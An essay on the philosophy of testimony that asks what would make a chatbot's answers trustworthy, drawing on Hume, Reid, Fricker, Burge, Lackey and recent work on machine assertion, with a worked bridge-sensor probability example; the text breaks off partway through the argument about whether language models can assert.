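# What trustworthy AI testimony would require beyond accurate text generation

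## What is testimony, and why is accurate text not enough?

Testimony, as philosophers use the word, is telling someone that something is so, in speech or writing, and offering this as a reason to believe it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* explains that testimony in this sense happens whenever one person tells another something, not only in courtrooms, where the word is mostly used in everyday English. A friend who mentions that the shop shuts at six gives testimony, and so does someone who writes a chemistry textbook. The testifier is whoever, or whatever, gives it. Testimony is a topic in epistemology, the part of philosophy that studies knowledge and the justification of beliefs. A new kind of case has recently arisen because people ask AI chatbots questions and believe the answers. Robin Hill, a lecturer in computer science, asked in Communications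 of the ACM whether research on testimony could help in understanding these programs, since their output, true or false, also takes the form of telling somebody something.

Much of what anyone knows rests on testimony. Miranda Fricker's *Group Testimony?* (2012) quotes the philosopher C. A. J. Coady's examples: his age, his date of birth, and the match between a passport number and the one in the Australian authorities' files. Coady had learned these things from other people, rather than by observing them or inferring them from what he had observed. People learn nearly all their history, geography and medicine the same way. Gelfert's *Testimony* (2018) reports that most philosophers consider testimony an important source of knowledge, and perhaps the only route to knowledge as broad and deep as people think they have. They include reductionists, who hold that a hearer needs positive reasons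 to trust a speaker, and anti-reductionists, who hold that a hearer may trust by default.

An exact definition is harder to agree on. *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out Coady's definition, which has three parts. First, the statement is evidence for what it states, and the speaker offers it as evidence. Second, the speaker has the competence, authority or credentials to state it truly. Third, the statement bears on an unresolved question and is directed to people who need evidence on it. Critics object that this definition excludes bad testimony. They argue that a wildly unreliable person who announces that human beings spontaneously combust all the time has still testified, just badly. The objection seems right, because if only good testimony counted as testimony, nobody could ask what makes testimony trustworthy.

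The philosopher Jennifer Lackey defines testimony separately for speakers and hearers. An act of communication is testimony for the speaker if they reasonably intend it to convey information, and for the hearer if they reasonably take it as conveying information. A chatbot's answer fits the hearer's definition more easily, because readers take it as information, while philosophers dispute whether anything in the machine intends to convey it.

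### Three kinds of grounds

Take a road bridge that closes to traffic in high winds. A woman in a café tells a driver, "The bridge is closed." She may have watched the barrier come down. She may have heard it from a bus driver. Or she may have noticed lorries backed up along the high street and drawn the conclusion. These are the three kinds of ground that a speaker can have: observation, another person's word, and inference. (Memory preserves a ground but does not supply a new one.)

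Each ground can fail in a different way. The woman who saw the barrier may have seen it an hour ago. The one who relies on the bus driver has grounds only as good as the driver's, and she may also have misheard. The one who reasoned from the lorries is wrong if they are queuing for the ferry. Yet each could say "The bridge is closed" with the same confidence. People ask "How do you know?" because the words don't show which ground the speaker has.

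How a speaker knows something can matter even when the possible grounds are of the same kind. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone warns that a plant is poison oak. Asked how they know, they might name a neighbour who knows a little about plants, or a botanist with a doctorate who studies that species. Either way, they are relying on another person's word, and the encyclopedia's entry allows that both sources can give knowledge. But the belief based on the botanist's word is better supported.

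When police rely on an informant, a good track record is usually not enough by itself. *Probable Cause*, a guide from the Alameda County District Attorney's Office to American law on the reliability of information, explains when officers may treat an informant as "tested". They must state how many accurate reports the informant has given before, though there is no minimum and a court might accept one. In most cases they must also show that the information came from personal knowledge and not from rumour or hearsay.

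Hearers can judge some claims without relying on the speaker, because they can inspect the evidence directly. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) gives the example of a mathematical proof, where a reader who can check the proof gains nothing from knowing who wrote it. When hearers cannot inspect the evidence, the speaker's expertise and incentives bear on how far to believe the claim. The same paper observes that AI systems are mostly the hearers of such claims, since users tell them things the systems cannot check directly.

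### Informants and sources of information

A driver could also learn about the bridge by looking at a wind gauge, without anyone telling them. Edward Craig's *Knowledge and the State of Nature* (1990) distinguishes these two ways of learning. Craig imagines a small community whose members share a language, depend on one another for information and differ in what they can find out. They need a way to pick out good informants, and Craig proposes that the concept of knowledge grew from that need.

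Kusch and McKenna (2018), in *The genealogical method in epistemology*, list what an inquirer looks for in an informant. The informant should be likely enough to be right for the inquirer's needs, honest, able to make the inquirer believe the answer, within reach, and understandable. The inquirer must also be able to detect that the informant is a good one. For example, if the question is whether a tiger is approaching the village, being at the top of a tree is a detectable sign of a good informant. Craig means the list to describe the typical case, and allows that the concept still has a use when some elements are missing.

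A source of information, by contrast, is anything from which an inquirer can gather information. Clocks, barometers and tree stumps are sources, and people can be too. Miranda Fricker imagines a friend who comes home from a match with a sunburned nose, which lets her infer that the afternoon was sunny. She could infer the same if she heard him mutter that he forgot the sun cream, or overheard him telling someone else. In none of these cases has he told *her* anything. He becomes her informant only when he tells her in response to her need to know.

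We can see what this adds when things go wrong. Fricker uses an example from Annette Baier in which Immanuel Kant's neighbours tell the time by his regular habits. If Kant sleeps in one morning, the neighbours may be annoyed, but he has not let them down. If instead a neighbour asks him the time and he reads it off a watch he knows to be unreliable, without saying so, he has let the neighbour down, even if the watch happens to be right. Craig describes the relationship as one in which people treat each other "as subjects with a common purpose, rather than as objects". MacBain (2004), in *Epistemic Analysis and the Possibility of Good Informants*, adds that an informant in Craig's sense, unlike a barometer, understands why the inquirer wants the information.

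The contested part of Craig's account is his claim that the concept of knowledge is tied to informants alone. One objection that MacBain discusses is that a person could know something and never tell anyone. But the distinction does not depend on Craig's theory of knowledge, and Fricker deliberately presents it without relying on the story about the imagined community.

Chatbots are hard to classify as either informants or mere sources of information. Petruzella (2025), in *The Inconsistency Critique*, points out that people check a thermometer for calibration, not honesty, and do not argue with its readings. They do argue with chatbots, accept corrections as meaningful, and get frustrated with evasive answers, as they would with an informant. Petruzella grants that this is not formal social science, but says readers can confirm it from their own habits and from how companies design the products.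 The observation is plausible, but it only shows how people treat chatbots, and people can treat something as an informant when it is at best a source.

### How a language model arrives at a sentence

A language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, produces text one piece (a word or part of a word) at a time. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next piece, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The probabilities come from the model's parameters, billions of numbers that developers set by training. They first train the model to predict a huge body of writing, then use examples and graded answers to train it to respond the way they want. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the result as a continuation of text that is often correct but comes from a system that does not weigh evidence or form beliefs.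 That last claim is debatable, but the narrower point that matters for testimony is that the model follows the same procedure whether or not the resulting sentence has a good basis. The basis depends on what went into the text that the model continues, and there are three main possibilities.

When a model recalls an answer from training, it draws on its parameters and consults no document. The contents of those parameters derive from things people wrote, so any grounds for the answer are other people's word, received very indirectly. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) argues that a model trained on text inherits the products of human testimony without the standing of a testifier. It predicts, from theory rather than measurement, that training preserves the general patterns of a practice more consistently than it preserves who said a thing and where it came from. If this holds,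 a model might reproduce the fact that a certain bridge closes in high winds but retain no record of whether the highway authority or a stranger on a forum said so.

In retrieval, software searches the web or a set of files when the user asks a question, and adds what it finds to the text that the model continues. The answer still rests on someone's word, but now that word comes from a particular document with an author and perhaps a date. Using a tool comes closest of the three to observation. The model writes a command, such as a request for the current reading from a sensor on the bridge, and other software runs it and adds the result to the text.

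All three can produce the same sentence. *The Polite Liar* (2025) gives the example of a system that tells a customer "Your package arrives Tuesday" without access to any tracking data, and classes this as an unjustified assertion. The same words would be justified if the system had the tracking data in front of it. Without that data, the assertion is unjustified even if the package does arrive on Tuesday. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells a similar human case from the philosopher Sanford Goldberg. Fred, who is normally reliable, makes up a story that Barney has been at a conference all day. Wilma believes him, and by luck Barney was there. Her belief is true and she had every reason to trust Fred, but it seems wrong to say that she knows.

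### The bridge

A single sentence that is true only by luck is easy to dismiss, but it is harder to see what could be wrong with a system that is right nearly all the time.

Suppose the bridge is open on 98% of days. A text generator that prints "The bridge is open" every morning is 98% accurate. A second system reads the bridge's sensor and reports its state with 97% accuracy on both open and closed days. The counts over 10,000 days are as follows.

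| | Always prints "open" | Reads the sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Open days (9,800), output "open" | 9,800 | 9,506 |
| Open days, output "closed" | 0 | 294 |
| Closed days (200), output "closed" | 0 | 194 |
| Closed days, output "open" | 200 | 6 |
| Correct outputs | 9,800 | 9,700 |

The generator is right on a hundred more days. But after reading its message, a driver faces the same 2% chance that the bridge is closed as before. The generator is also wrong on all 200 days when a driver most needed a different message.

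The sensor system prints "closed" on 488 days, and on 194 of those the bridge really is closed. In the form of Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

P(closed, given "closed") = (0.02 × 0.97) ÷ (0.02 × 0.97 + 0.98 × 0.03) = 0.0194 ÷ 0.0488 ≈ 0.40

So a "closed" message raises the chance of closure from 2% to about 40%. An "open" message from the same source lowers it to about 0.06%, since only 6 of 9,512 such messages are wrong. The messages are informative because "closed" is about 32 times as likely to appear when the bridge is closed as when it is open (97% versus 3%). The generator is equally likely to produce "open" in both states, so its message gives readers no reason to change their estimate.

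Varying the output would not solve this problem. A generator that printed "closed" at random on 2% of days would match the bridge's long-run record and be right about 96% of the time, but on the days it printed "closed", the chance that the bridge was closed would still be 2%. Hedging would not help either. Printing "98% likely to be open" every day is perfectly calibrated, meaning that the stated confidence matches how often the statement proves right, but it is only a fair summary of the bridge's history and contains no information specific to today.

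A report, then, has to depend on the fact it reports, so that if the fact had been different, the report probably would have been too. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) applies a similar condition to what language models output about their own minds. The words must refer to the thing in question, and that thing must help cause them. Šekrst found that the models' stock denial of consciousness was almost absent from the large body of text used in early training but common in the small set of example dialogues used later. If those dialogues fully explain the denial, the models would produce it whether or not it was true.

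A model's answer can depend on a fact through many intermediaries. A model that dates the Battle of Hastings to 1066 without consulting a document is connected to the battle by chronicles, historians and textbooks. If the battle had happened in 1067, the model would presumably give that year instead. Recall from training may work well for settled facts like this, but not for the condition of a bridge this morning, because the model's parameters were set before then.

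Even the sensor system is wrong on 294 of the 488 days when it prints an unqualified "The bridge is closed", or about six times in ten. The driver would do better with a message that the sensor indicates a closure but false alarms are common, and might then phone the bridge office before taking a long detour.

A trustworthy report about the bridge therefore needs evidence that connects it to the bridge's state today. It needs checking, because sensors stick and web pages go out of date. It also needs someone whom the stranded driver can hold to account and who has reason to correct the fault. The wording should make clear whether the report rests on a sensor reading or a guess, and should not present a reading as certain. Others should also be able to trace the sentence on the screen through a record back to the sensor and the time of the reading.

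## When may a hearer believe what they are told?

Drivers who are told that a bridge is closed usually cannot check for themselves, so they must decide whether to believe it. *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models* (DuVall, 2026) compares two similar cases. In both, a hearer is told that the main road through town is closed for construction, the hearer believes it, and the road is in fact closed. In the first case, the news comes from a friend the hearer knows to be truthful and usually right about such things. In the second, it comes from a new neighbour the hearer has never met, and the hearer has no evidence about whether the neighbour is reliable. Almost everyone would call the belief in the first case justified, but philosophers have argued about cases like the second since the eighteenth century.

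The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines the two main positions, reductionism and anti-reductionism, labels that Coady used in a 1973 article. Reductionists hold that a hearer is justified in believing a speaker if and only if the hearer has positive reasons to think the testimony reliable and has no undefeated defeater. The positive reasons must not ultimately rest on testimony. A defeater is a reason for doubt that removes or weakens the justification for a belief, and further information can defeat it in turn. For example, a report that the speaker is a practical joker is a defeater, but it loses its force if the hearer learns that the report was about someone else. Anti-reductionists require only that the hearer have no undefeated defeater. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes reductionism as putting the heavier burden on the hearer.

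Both sides agree that nobody should simply believe a known practical joker. They disagree about what to do when the hearer has no evidence either way.

### Hume on witnesses

Reductionists usually trace their tradition to David Hume's *Of Miracles* (1748). The essay is mainly an attack on reports of miracles, but it opens with a short general account of why people believe witnesses.

Hume argues that people can infer one event from another only through experience. Nothing in fire, considered by itself, reveals that it will burn wood, so people learn this by repeatedly seeing the two go together. A report and the event it describes are also separate events, so people must learn the connection between them in the same way. Hume concludes that our confidence in witnesses comes only from "our observation of the veracity of human testimony", that is, from seeing that reports usually match the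 facts. Experience also teaches people that memories are fairly good, that most people are inclined to tell the truth, and that they feel shame when caught lying, which helps explain the match. Hume says that if experience had not shown this, we would have no confidence in testimony at all.

Trust should therefore come in degrees. A hundred experiences on one side and fifty on the other leave a person doubtful, but a hundred against one make them fairly sure. Some kinds of report are also less reliable than others. Hume's example is gossip in country towns, where neighbours say that two young people of equal rank will marry if they meet even twice. Sensible people wait for better evidence before believing it. Hume says a hearer should also be less confident when witnesses contradict one another, are few or of doubtful character, have an interest in what they affirm, or speak with hesitation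 or too much vehemence.

A hearer's experience of the world can also count against a good witness's report. Most of the bridge sensor's "closed" messages were false alarms because closures were rare, and a witness's reports of a rare event can be mostly false for the same reason. If a witness is right 99 times in 100 about whether an event has occurred, and the event occurs on one day in 10,000, only about 1% of the witness's reports that it occurred are true. Hume subtracted contrary experiences from favourable ones instead of calculating this way, but he reached a similar conclusion. He thought that an Indian prince who refused to believe the first accounts of frost "reasoned justly", although the accounts were true.

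Scholars disagree about what Hume took the observations to establish. Faulkner (1998), in *David Hume's Reductionist Epistemology of Testimony*, argues that observing reports and facts together teaches us about human nature, and that this knowledge is what justifies our trust. O'Brien (2020) goes further, reading the discussion of historical testimony in Hume's earlier *Treatise of Human Nature* as anti-reductionist. If this reading is right, Hume did not hold the reductionist view now called "Humean".

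### Reid's two principles

Thomas Reid, a Scottish contemporary of Hume, gave the classic opposing account in *An Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764). *Refining Reid's Principle of Credulity* quotes a passage in which he says that God intended people to be social and to get most of their knowledge from others, and so gave them two principles that "tally with each other". The principle of veracity is a tendency to speak the truth and to use words to convey what one really thinks. Reid held that it operates even in the greatest liars, who tell the truth far more often than they lie. The principle of credulity is a disposition to rely on other people's truthfulness and to believe what they say.

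Reid argued that credulity is natural rather than learned. If people learned to trust others through experience and reasoning, small children would trust least and grow more trusting with age. In fact, children believe nearly everything, and they become more careful with experience. Reid also thought that most people could not find reasons for believing even a thousandth of what they are told.

Hume could accept all of this as psychology. A natural tendency to trust does not show that people are entitled to trust, since some natural tendencies may lead to mistakes. Reid, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents him, answers by comparing testimony with perception. People believe what they see without first proving that their eyes are reliable, and any reason to treat perception as a basic source of justification is matched by a similar reason for testimony. Humans are disposed to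 tell the truth and to believe what they hear, and they have some sense of when a speaker is not to be trusted. The comparison seems fair as far as it goes, but a disposition to believe serves hearers well only if the speakers around them are truthful enough, and one could find that out only by observation.

### Has anyone checked enough?

Coady's objection to Hume concerns the word "our" in "our observation". If "our" means each hearer's own, hardly anyone has confirmed that testimony is generally reliable. Doing so would require comparing a large number of reports about history, medicine, biology and other subjects with the facts, and most people lack the time and resources. Coady could not check even his own date of birth in this way.

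Alternatively, "our observation" might mean the pooled experience of humanity. But each hearer knows about nearly all of that experience through other people's reports, so the argument relies on what it was meant to establish. The encyclopedia gives the example of a chain of informants. I might rely on Bill to confirm what Alice told me, and on Carly to confirm that Bill is usually right. To check on Carly, I must either go back to Alice or Bill, which is circular, or bring in Donald, whom I would also need to check.

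On Faulkner's reading, Hume has a partial reply. We can learn what people are like by observing how friends and neighbours behave on matters that are easier to check than the dates of battles. We find that people mostly remember things and dislike being exposed as liars, and we can extend this to historians. This gives us more reason to trust historians' honesty than their accuracy, since a chronicler who was ashamed to be caught lying could still have miscounted an army.

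Coady also had a more ambitious argument, that testimony could not have turned out to be generally unreliable. According to *Against Coady on Hume on Testimony*, he drew on the philosophers Donald Davidson and Ludwig Wittgenstein to argue that communication is possible only if a good many beliefs are true. On this view, if people's words had no regular connection with the things around them, nobody could learn what the words meant, and so nobody could discover that the reports were false. The paper itself sides with Hume. Even if Coady is right, his argument doesn't justify believing testimony on every subject. A language could presumably survive in a town where people told the truth about food and the weather but regularly lied about money, and a visitor there would not be justified in believing what they heard about money.

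### This speaker, on this topic

The Oxford philosopher Elizabeth Fricker (1994), in *Against Gullibility*, agrees with Coady that it is hopeless to try to confirm the reliability of testimony as a whole without relying on testimony. (She is a different philosopher from Miranda Fricker, who wrote about informants.) But she denies that hearers need to do so. She sets out her opponents' argument in four steps:

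1. People can gain knowledge from testimony, and often do.
2. A hearer generally cannot confirm, independently, that a given speaker is trustworthy.
3. So people can gain knowledge from testimony only if hearers have a right to presume that speakers are trustworthy.
4. So hearers have such a right.

Fricker accepts the first step and rejects the second. Her position, local reductionism, requires only grounds to trust this speaker about this matter on this occasion. General statistics about testimony would not settle whether a hearer has those grounds anyway. A notoriously inaccurate speaker can still be right about what they had for breakfast, and a normally reliable one may go wrong on a subject that upsets them.

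To be trustworthy in making a particular statement, a speaker must be sincere, meaning that they believe it, and competent on the matter. Fricker defines competence with a conditional: if the speaker were sincerely to assert that P on this occasion, then P would be true. The "would" matters because Fricker wants competence to depend on what the speaker is like, so that evidence about the speaker can support the claim and not only the other way round. If competence required only that the speaker not assert P while P is false, any speaker would meet the requirement whenever P happened to be true, even by guessing. A hearer who already knew that the road was closed could then certify a stranger as competent without knowing anything about them.

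For the same reason, Fricker does not lower the estimate of a speaker's trustworthiness just because the speaker says something unlikely. In the calculation above, the witness's accuracy remains 99 in 100 after they report the rare event. The hearer weighs that record against the other evidence, and may reasonably disbelieve the report while still considering the witness trustworthy.

To establish sincerity and competence, an ordinary hearer has to monitor the speaker throughout the conversation, so that they would notice and respond to any signs of untrustworthiness. They do not need to vet the speaker as a security service would. Much of the monitoring is unconscious, and afterwards the hearer may be able to say only that "she seemed perfectly normal". Fricker thinks of the task as explaining why the speaker said what they did. If a sensible friend claims to have seen flying saucers, the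 hearer wonders whether the friend is joking, has been tricked, has gone mad or really saw them. Whether to believe the claim depends on which explanation is best.

By default, the hearer may assume that a speaker is sincere unless something suggests otherwise. They may also assume competence, but only on subjects people are nearly always right about, such as their own name, where they work, or a familiar object in front of them. On harder subjects, the hearer needs specific knowledge of the speaker's abilities and circumstances. If the new neighbour has just walked past the barrier and says the road is closed, the hearer can believe it. If the neighbour adds that it will stay closed until March, the hearer needs some idea of how the neighbour knows. Fricker also notes that people are less ready to believe a speaker without checking their credentials when the truth of the statement matters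 very much.

Fricker denies that these defaults amount to a right to presume trustworthiness. Such a right would excuse the hearer from assessing the speaker, whereas a default is a rule for making that assessment. The defaults also hold only in communities where nearly all apparently sincere statements are sincere and people are nearly always right about everyday matters. In reply to Coady's argument from communication, Fricker grants that a language would wither if people lied too often, but says that the minimum level of truthfulness it needs is quite low and sets no limit on how often any one person can lie.

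Fricker's position is less reductionist than its name suggests. The encyclopedia defines reductionism as requiring positive reasons that do not ultimately rest on testimony. For Fricker, the hearer's evidence about a speaker's record must not rely on that speaker's own word, but the hearer may use a general picture of the world that other people's testimony helped to build. People can meet this demand, but accepting it means giving up the attempt to justify all testimony without relying on any, which Fricker considers a mistaken aim anyway.

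### Burge's rational source

In *Content Preservation* (1993), Tyler Burge offered a very different defence of trust. His acceptance principle is that a person is entitled to accept something as true if it is presented as true and they can understand it, unless there are stronger reasons not to. Burge distinguishes entitlement from justification, which consists in having a reason. An entitlement is a right to rely on something without having such a reason, as people rely on memory without having an argument that it is reliable.

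The argument for the principle runs roughly as follows:

1. The hearer understands a message, and the message is presented as true.
2. Producing an intelligible message requires rational abilities, so the message appears to come from a rational source, or from something that depends on one.
3. Reason is a guide to truth, and one of its functions is to present the truth.
4. So, unless something indicates otherwise, an intelligible message that is presented as true comes from a source of truth.
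5. So the hearer may accept it, without first collecting evidence about the speaker, until stronger reasons against it appear.

Burge holds that the principle is a priori, which means that its force does not come from experience. People use their ears to hear a message, but on Burge's account their entitlement to believe it does not come from a record of past messages that turned out to be true. Hume held the opposite view. He said that we see no a priori connection between testimony and reality, and that we rely on witnesses only because we are used to finding that the two agree.

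The third step is the questionable one, because a perfectly rational person can have excellent reasons to lie. Burge answers that lying puts some special personal interest in conflict with reason's general function of presenting the truth, and that a hearer who sees no sign of such an interest can disregard the possibility of a lie. But special interests are common, and hearers often cannot see them. Elizabeth Fricker's argument against any blanket right to trust also applies here. If a significant share of the members of a class lack some property, one should not infer that a thing has the property merely because it belongs to the class. It is common sense that false statements are quite frequent on some subjects. Burge would reply that an entitlement is not an inference. That answers the objection as worded, but a hearer who knows how often people are wrong about a subject still has a reason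 for caution.

### Gullibility

Critics of anti-reductionism say that it permits gullibility. If hearers need no positive reasons to believe a speaker, then a reader with no reason for doubt could justifiably believe a random blogger.

An anti-reductionist can answer that real readers always have a reason to doubt an anonymous blog, because anyone who has used the internet knows that such blogs are often wrong. This knowledge is a defeater. Reid's view of childhood fits this answer well, because he expected experience to restrain a child's initially generous trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Sanford Goldberg and David Henderson as anti-reductionists who require hearers both to lack defeaters and to watch for them.

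With this addition, the anti-reductionist's hearer behaves almost exactly like Fricker's. Fricker says that an obligation to watch constantly for signs of untrustworthiness is not very different from an obligation to assess the speaker. The remaining disagreement is whether the watching is part of what gives the hearer a justification, as Fricker holds, or protects a justification the hearer already has, as anti-reductionists hold.

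Both positions would be somewhat weaker if people are bad at noticing the signs. Fricker assumed that few people are expert liars and that an insincere speaker's manner very often gives them away. Kourken Michaelian and Joseph Shieber, whose work the encyclopedia cites, argue from social psychology that people are not very good at telling when testimony is false. Others, including Dan Sperber and Paul Harris, use other evidence to argue the opposite. As an invented example, suppose someone hears 2,000 statements, of which 100 are lies and the rest are true. They notice a fifth of the lies and wrongly suspect one true statement in twenty, so they reject 20 lies and 95 truths. Of the 1,885 statements they believe, 1,805 are true, or 95.8%. If they had believed everything, the figure would have been 95%, so monitoring speakers' manner gains this hearer very little. Checking competence may be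 more useful, since it depends more on what the hearer knows about the subject and the speaker's position than on spotting a nervous voice.

Reductionists face a related problem with strangers. A traveller in a new country asks someone on the street for directions and is told that the hotel is three blocks away. The traveller seems justified in believing this, but knows next to nothing about the speaker. Tim Kenyon replies that the traveller can use information about the context. That seems right for most cases, since residents tend to know where nearby hotels are and have little to gain by sending strangers the wrong way. But a traveller who had no idea how people there treat such questions would have much less justification for believing the answer.

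### Small children

A three-year-old learns a lot from their parents but has not lived long enough to confirm much of it. If justification requires positive reasons independent of testimony, the child seems not to be justified in believing what the parents say. Critics consider this a decisive objection to reductionism, and it applies to both the global and local versions.

Fricker gives two replies in a note. Children learn to lie remarkably early, so they may also grasp early that a speaker can say something false. And if the theory still seems too demanding, the mistake may be to assume that all knowledge requires justification. In a 1995 paper, Fricker adopted a compromise that requires positive reasons of adults but not of children in the developmental phase. This gives the right answer for the three-year-old, but it sets two standards and leaves unclear when a child passes from one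 to the other.

Jennifer Lackey has argued that the objection does not favour anti-reductionism either. If small children cannot have reasons for trusting a speaker, it is hard to see how they could recognise and respond to reasons for doubting one. Anti-reductionists say that a belief is justified when the hearer has no undefeated defeaters, but a hearer who cannot have defeaters meets that condition trivially. Both sides therefore need a separate account of children.

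### The alien's diary

Lackey's best-known case against anti-reductionism removes the background knowledge that usually helps a hearer. You see some aliens drop what appears to be a diary written in English. According to its entries, hungry tigers have eaten some of the writer's friends. You have no reason to think this is false, but you know nothing about the aliens, so you have no reason to think it is true either. You don't know whether they write diaries to record events or to amuse one another, whether they lie habitually, or whether their words mean what yours do. Lackey concludes that believing the diary would be irrational, and hence that the absence of defeaters is not enough to justify belief.

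The answer that worked for the blogger does not work here, because the reader has no experience of alien diaries to count against this one. An anti-reductionist could say that complete ignorance about a speaker is itself a defeater. But that would require the hearer to know something in the speaker's favour, and anti-reductionists deny that hearers need such knowledge. Burge could still say that an intelligible diary shows that its writer is rational, which gives the reader some entitlement to believe it. Most people will find this too generous, though not absurd, because a page of coherent English is at least a sign that somebody with a mind wrote it.

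The case also shows how much the older accounts depend on facts about human beings. Hume appealed to human memory and shame, Reid to dispositions in human nature, and Fricker relies on a commonsense psychology that hearers use to explain what speakers do. A hearer nearly always knows something of this kind about a human speaker, even a stranger, so the theories seldom differ much in their practical advice about human testimony, but they do differ when the speaker is not human.

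Lackey defends dualism, the view that whether a hearer is justified in believing what they are told depends on both the speaker and the hearer. She illustrates the speaker's part with Stella, a creationist teacher who has read the textbooks on evolution but does not believe them. Stella tells her pupils that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*. Lackey argues that the pupils can come to know this from Stella, even though Stella does not know it herself because she does not believe it. If so, speakers need not know or even believe what they say, as long as the statement is reliable. Many philosophers disagree, holding that speakers can pass on only knowledge that they have. Fricker's requirement of sincerity would also count against Stella.

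Reliability on the speaker's side is not sufficient, as another of Lackey's cases brings out. Quinn is so infatuated with his friend Kevin that he would believe anything Kevin said. Kevin truthfully tells him that he is moving to Brooklyn. The statement could hardly be more reliable, since Kevin is the one who is moving, but Quinn would have believed it even with massive evidence that Kevin was lying. Lackey denies that Quinn knows. A hearer must be able to respond to counterevidence, must have no undefeated defeaters, and must have some positive reasons for accepting the statement. These reasons can be much weaker than those that reductionists ask for. They need only make it not irrational to rely on the speaker, because the speaker's actual reliability does the rest. Lackey also requires surroundings that are suitable for receiving reliable testimony. A visitor who happens to ask the one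 honest person in a town full of liars has been lucky. (Defenders of the assurance view look elsewhere, to the responsibility that a speaker takes for the truth of what they say.)

Christopoulos (2019), in *A Hybrid View in the Epistemology of Testimony*, objects that hybrid positions still suffer from the problems that motivated them. For Lackey, the difficulty is how strong the hearer's reasons must be. Reasons weak enough for a three-year-old to have might also be available to the reader of the diary, and a standard strict enough to rule out the diary may rule out the child too. I think the two cases differ more than this objection allows. A three-year-old has spent years hearing a parent say that the soup is hot and then finding that it is, whereas the reader of the diary has no experience with aliens. A younger child is a harder case, and Lackey's position sets no exact threshold.

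The table sets out what each philosopher requires before a hearer may believe a statement.

| | The speaker | The hearer | The surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hume | Is a witness of a kind that experience has found reliable | Has observed that such reports usually match the facts, and weighs contrary evidence | Reports of this kind and facts go together regularly |
| Reid | Has the natural human disposition to tell the truth | Trusts by nature, and learns from experience when to doubt | Speakers are mostly truthful, so that trust and truthfulness match |
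| Coady | Shares a language whose users often speak truly | Trusts by default, unless there is reason for doubt | Enough beliefs are true for communication to be possible |
| Elizabeth Fricker | Is sincere in this statement and competent on this matter | Monitors the speaker, and on harder subjects knows something specific about them | Apparent sincerity is nearly always real, and people are nearly always right about everyday matters |
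| Burge | Appears to be a rational source presenting something as true | Understands the message and has no stronger reason against it | No special condition, though signs of unreliability can override the entitlement |
| Lackey | Makes a reliable statement, whether or not they believe it | Can respond to counterevidence, has no undefeated defeaters, and has some positive reasons | Are suitable for receiving reliable testimony |

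## Can a machine assert, or stand behind what it says?

Unlike a wind gauge, a friend who tells a driver that the road is closed takes responsibility for the truth of that claim. According to the assurance view, this is what gives the driver a reason to believe it. Richard Moran defended the view in *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005), distinguishing believing a speaker from believing a statement and arguing that telling offers a different kind of reason from ordinary evidence. In a passage that Goldberg quotes, Moran adds that speakers openly give their words this value as a reason for belief by presenting them as an assertion.

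The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses an example from Kant to explain the difference between giving evidence and inviting belief. A man who packs a suitcase in front of you, with no plan to leave, gives you misleading evidence but does not invite you to believe anything. If he says "I am leaving town", he invites you to believe him and is responsible for the truth of what he said.

Edward Hinchman's *Telling as Inviting to Trust* (2005) also treats telling as an invitation. Turning down the invitation can be a slight. You would expect a stranger to be offended if you asked them for directions and then asked someone else while they watched, but checking one map against another offends no one. Accepting the invitation also gives the hearer the right to refer challenges back to the speaker. If a passenger challenges a driver's belief that the road is closed, the driver can name the friend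 who said so and leave the friend to justify it.

Anyone can give an assurance, including liars and people who are guessing. Moran replies that an assurance provides a reason to believe, but whether it is a good reason depends on background conditions, such as whether the speaker is in a position to know. Putriningrum objects in *The Importance of Sincerity* that assurance alone is still weak support, because even a sincere speaker may not be fully committed to what they say. Other philosophers hold that speakers stake their reputations on what they say, and that noticing this gives hearers a reason to believe them. On this account, assurance is a kind of evidence, because people with something to lose tend to be more careful.

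Human speakers usually offer assurance and evidence together, so it is hard to tell which one justifies the listener's belief. A chatbot could provide evidence without assurance, because its answers might be accurate even though no one has given their word.

### The case against machine testimony

Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that machines cannot give their word. Philosophers of technology already worry about a "responsibility gap", which arises when a machine causes harm and nobody had enough control over it to deserve the blame. Sparrow and Flenady argue that a testimony gap comes with it:

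1. Machines cannot bear moral responsibility for what they do.
2. To assert something is to perform an action and take responsibility for it.
3. So machines cannot assert anything, and their outputs are not testimony.
4. So a machine's output gives people a reason to believe something only if a person accepts responsibility for the output.

Most writers on the ethics of AI accept the first step. Sparrow and Flenady accept it because they think responsibility makes sense only for something that could feel remorse and suffer punishment, and that we could not tell whether something like a filing cabinet could do either. They add that readers may accept it for other reasons.

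The second step comes from the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that making a claim commits the speaker to what follows from it. Someone who says that an object is made entirely of copper should accept that it conducts electricity and deny that it is made of aluminium. These commitments extend to actions. A two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire, but makes no move to grab a favourite toy and run, does not understand what the words mean.

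Brandom also imagines a parrot that reliably squawks "That is red" when it sees something red. A listener can infer that something red is there, as they could from a photocell. Brandom thinks a person's statement offers more, because the listener can use the statement itself as a premise. But a listener who has inferred from the squawk that the object is red can also infer that it is coloured and not green, even though the parrot can't take responsibility for any of these claims.

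Sparrow and Flenady compare AI outputs to a parrot's squawks. They accept that someone may watch a machine over time, conclude that its outputs track some fact, and form beliefs on that basis, as long as they take responsibility for doing so. But they also say that outputs are "evidentially worthless" unless a human vouches for them. This seems too strong, because a person who has checked the machine's record has evidence whether or not anyone else has vouched for it, even if the outputs may be worthless to someone who knows nothing about the machine.

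Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, reaches a similar conclusion from the ethics of conversation. The argument has six steps:

1. A cooperative speaker must have discursive respect for the hearer.
2. Present-day language models are incapable of discursive respect.
3. So they are incapable of cooperative speech.
4. Asserting requires the ability to pass on knowledge in the way that fully successful assertions do.
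5. Passing on knowledge in that way requires the ability to speak cooperatively.
6. So present-day language models cannot make assertions.

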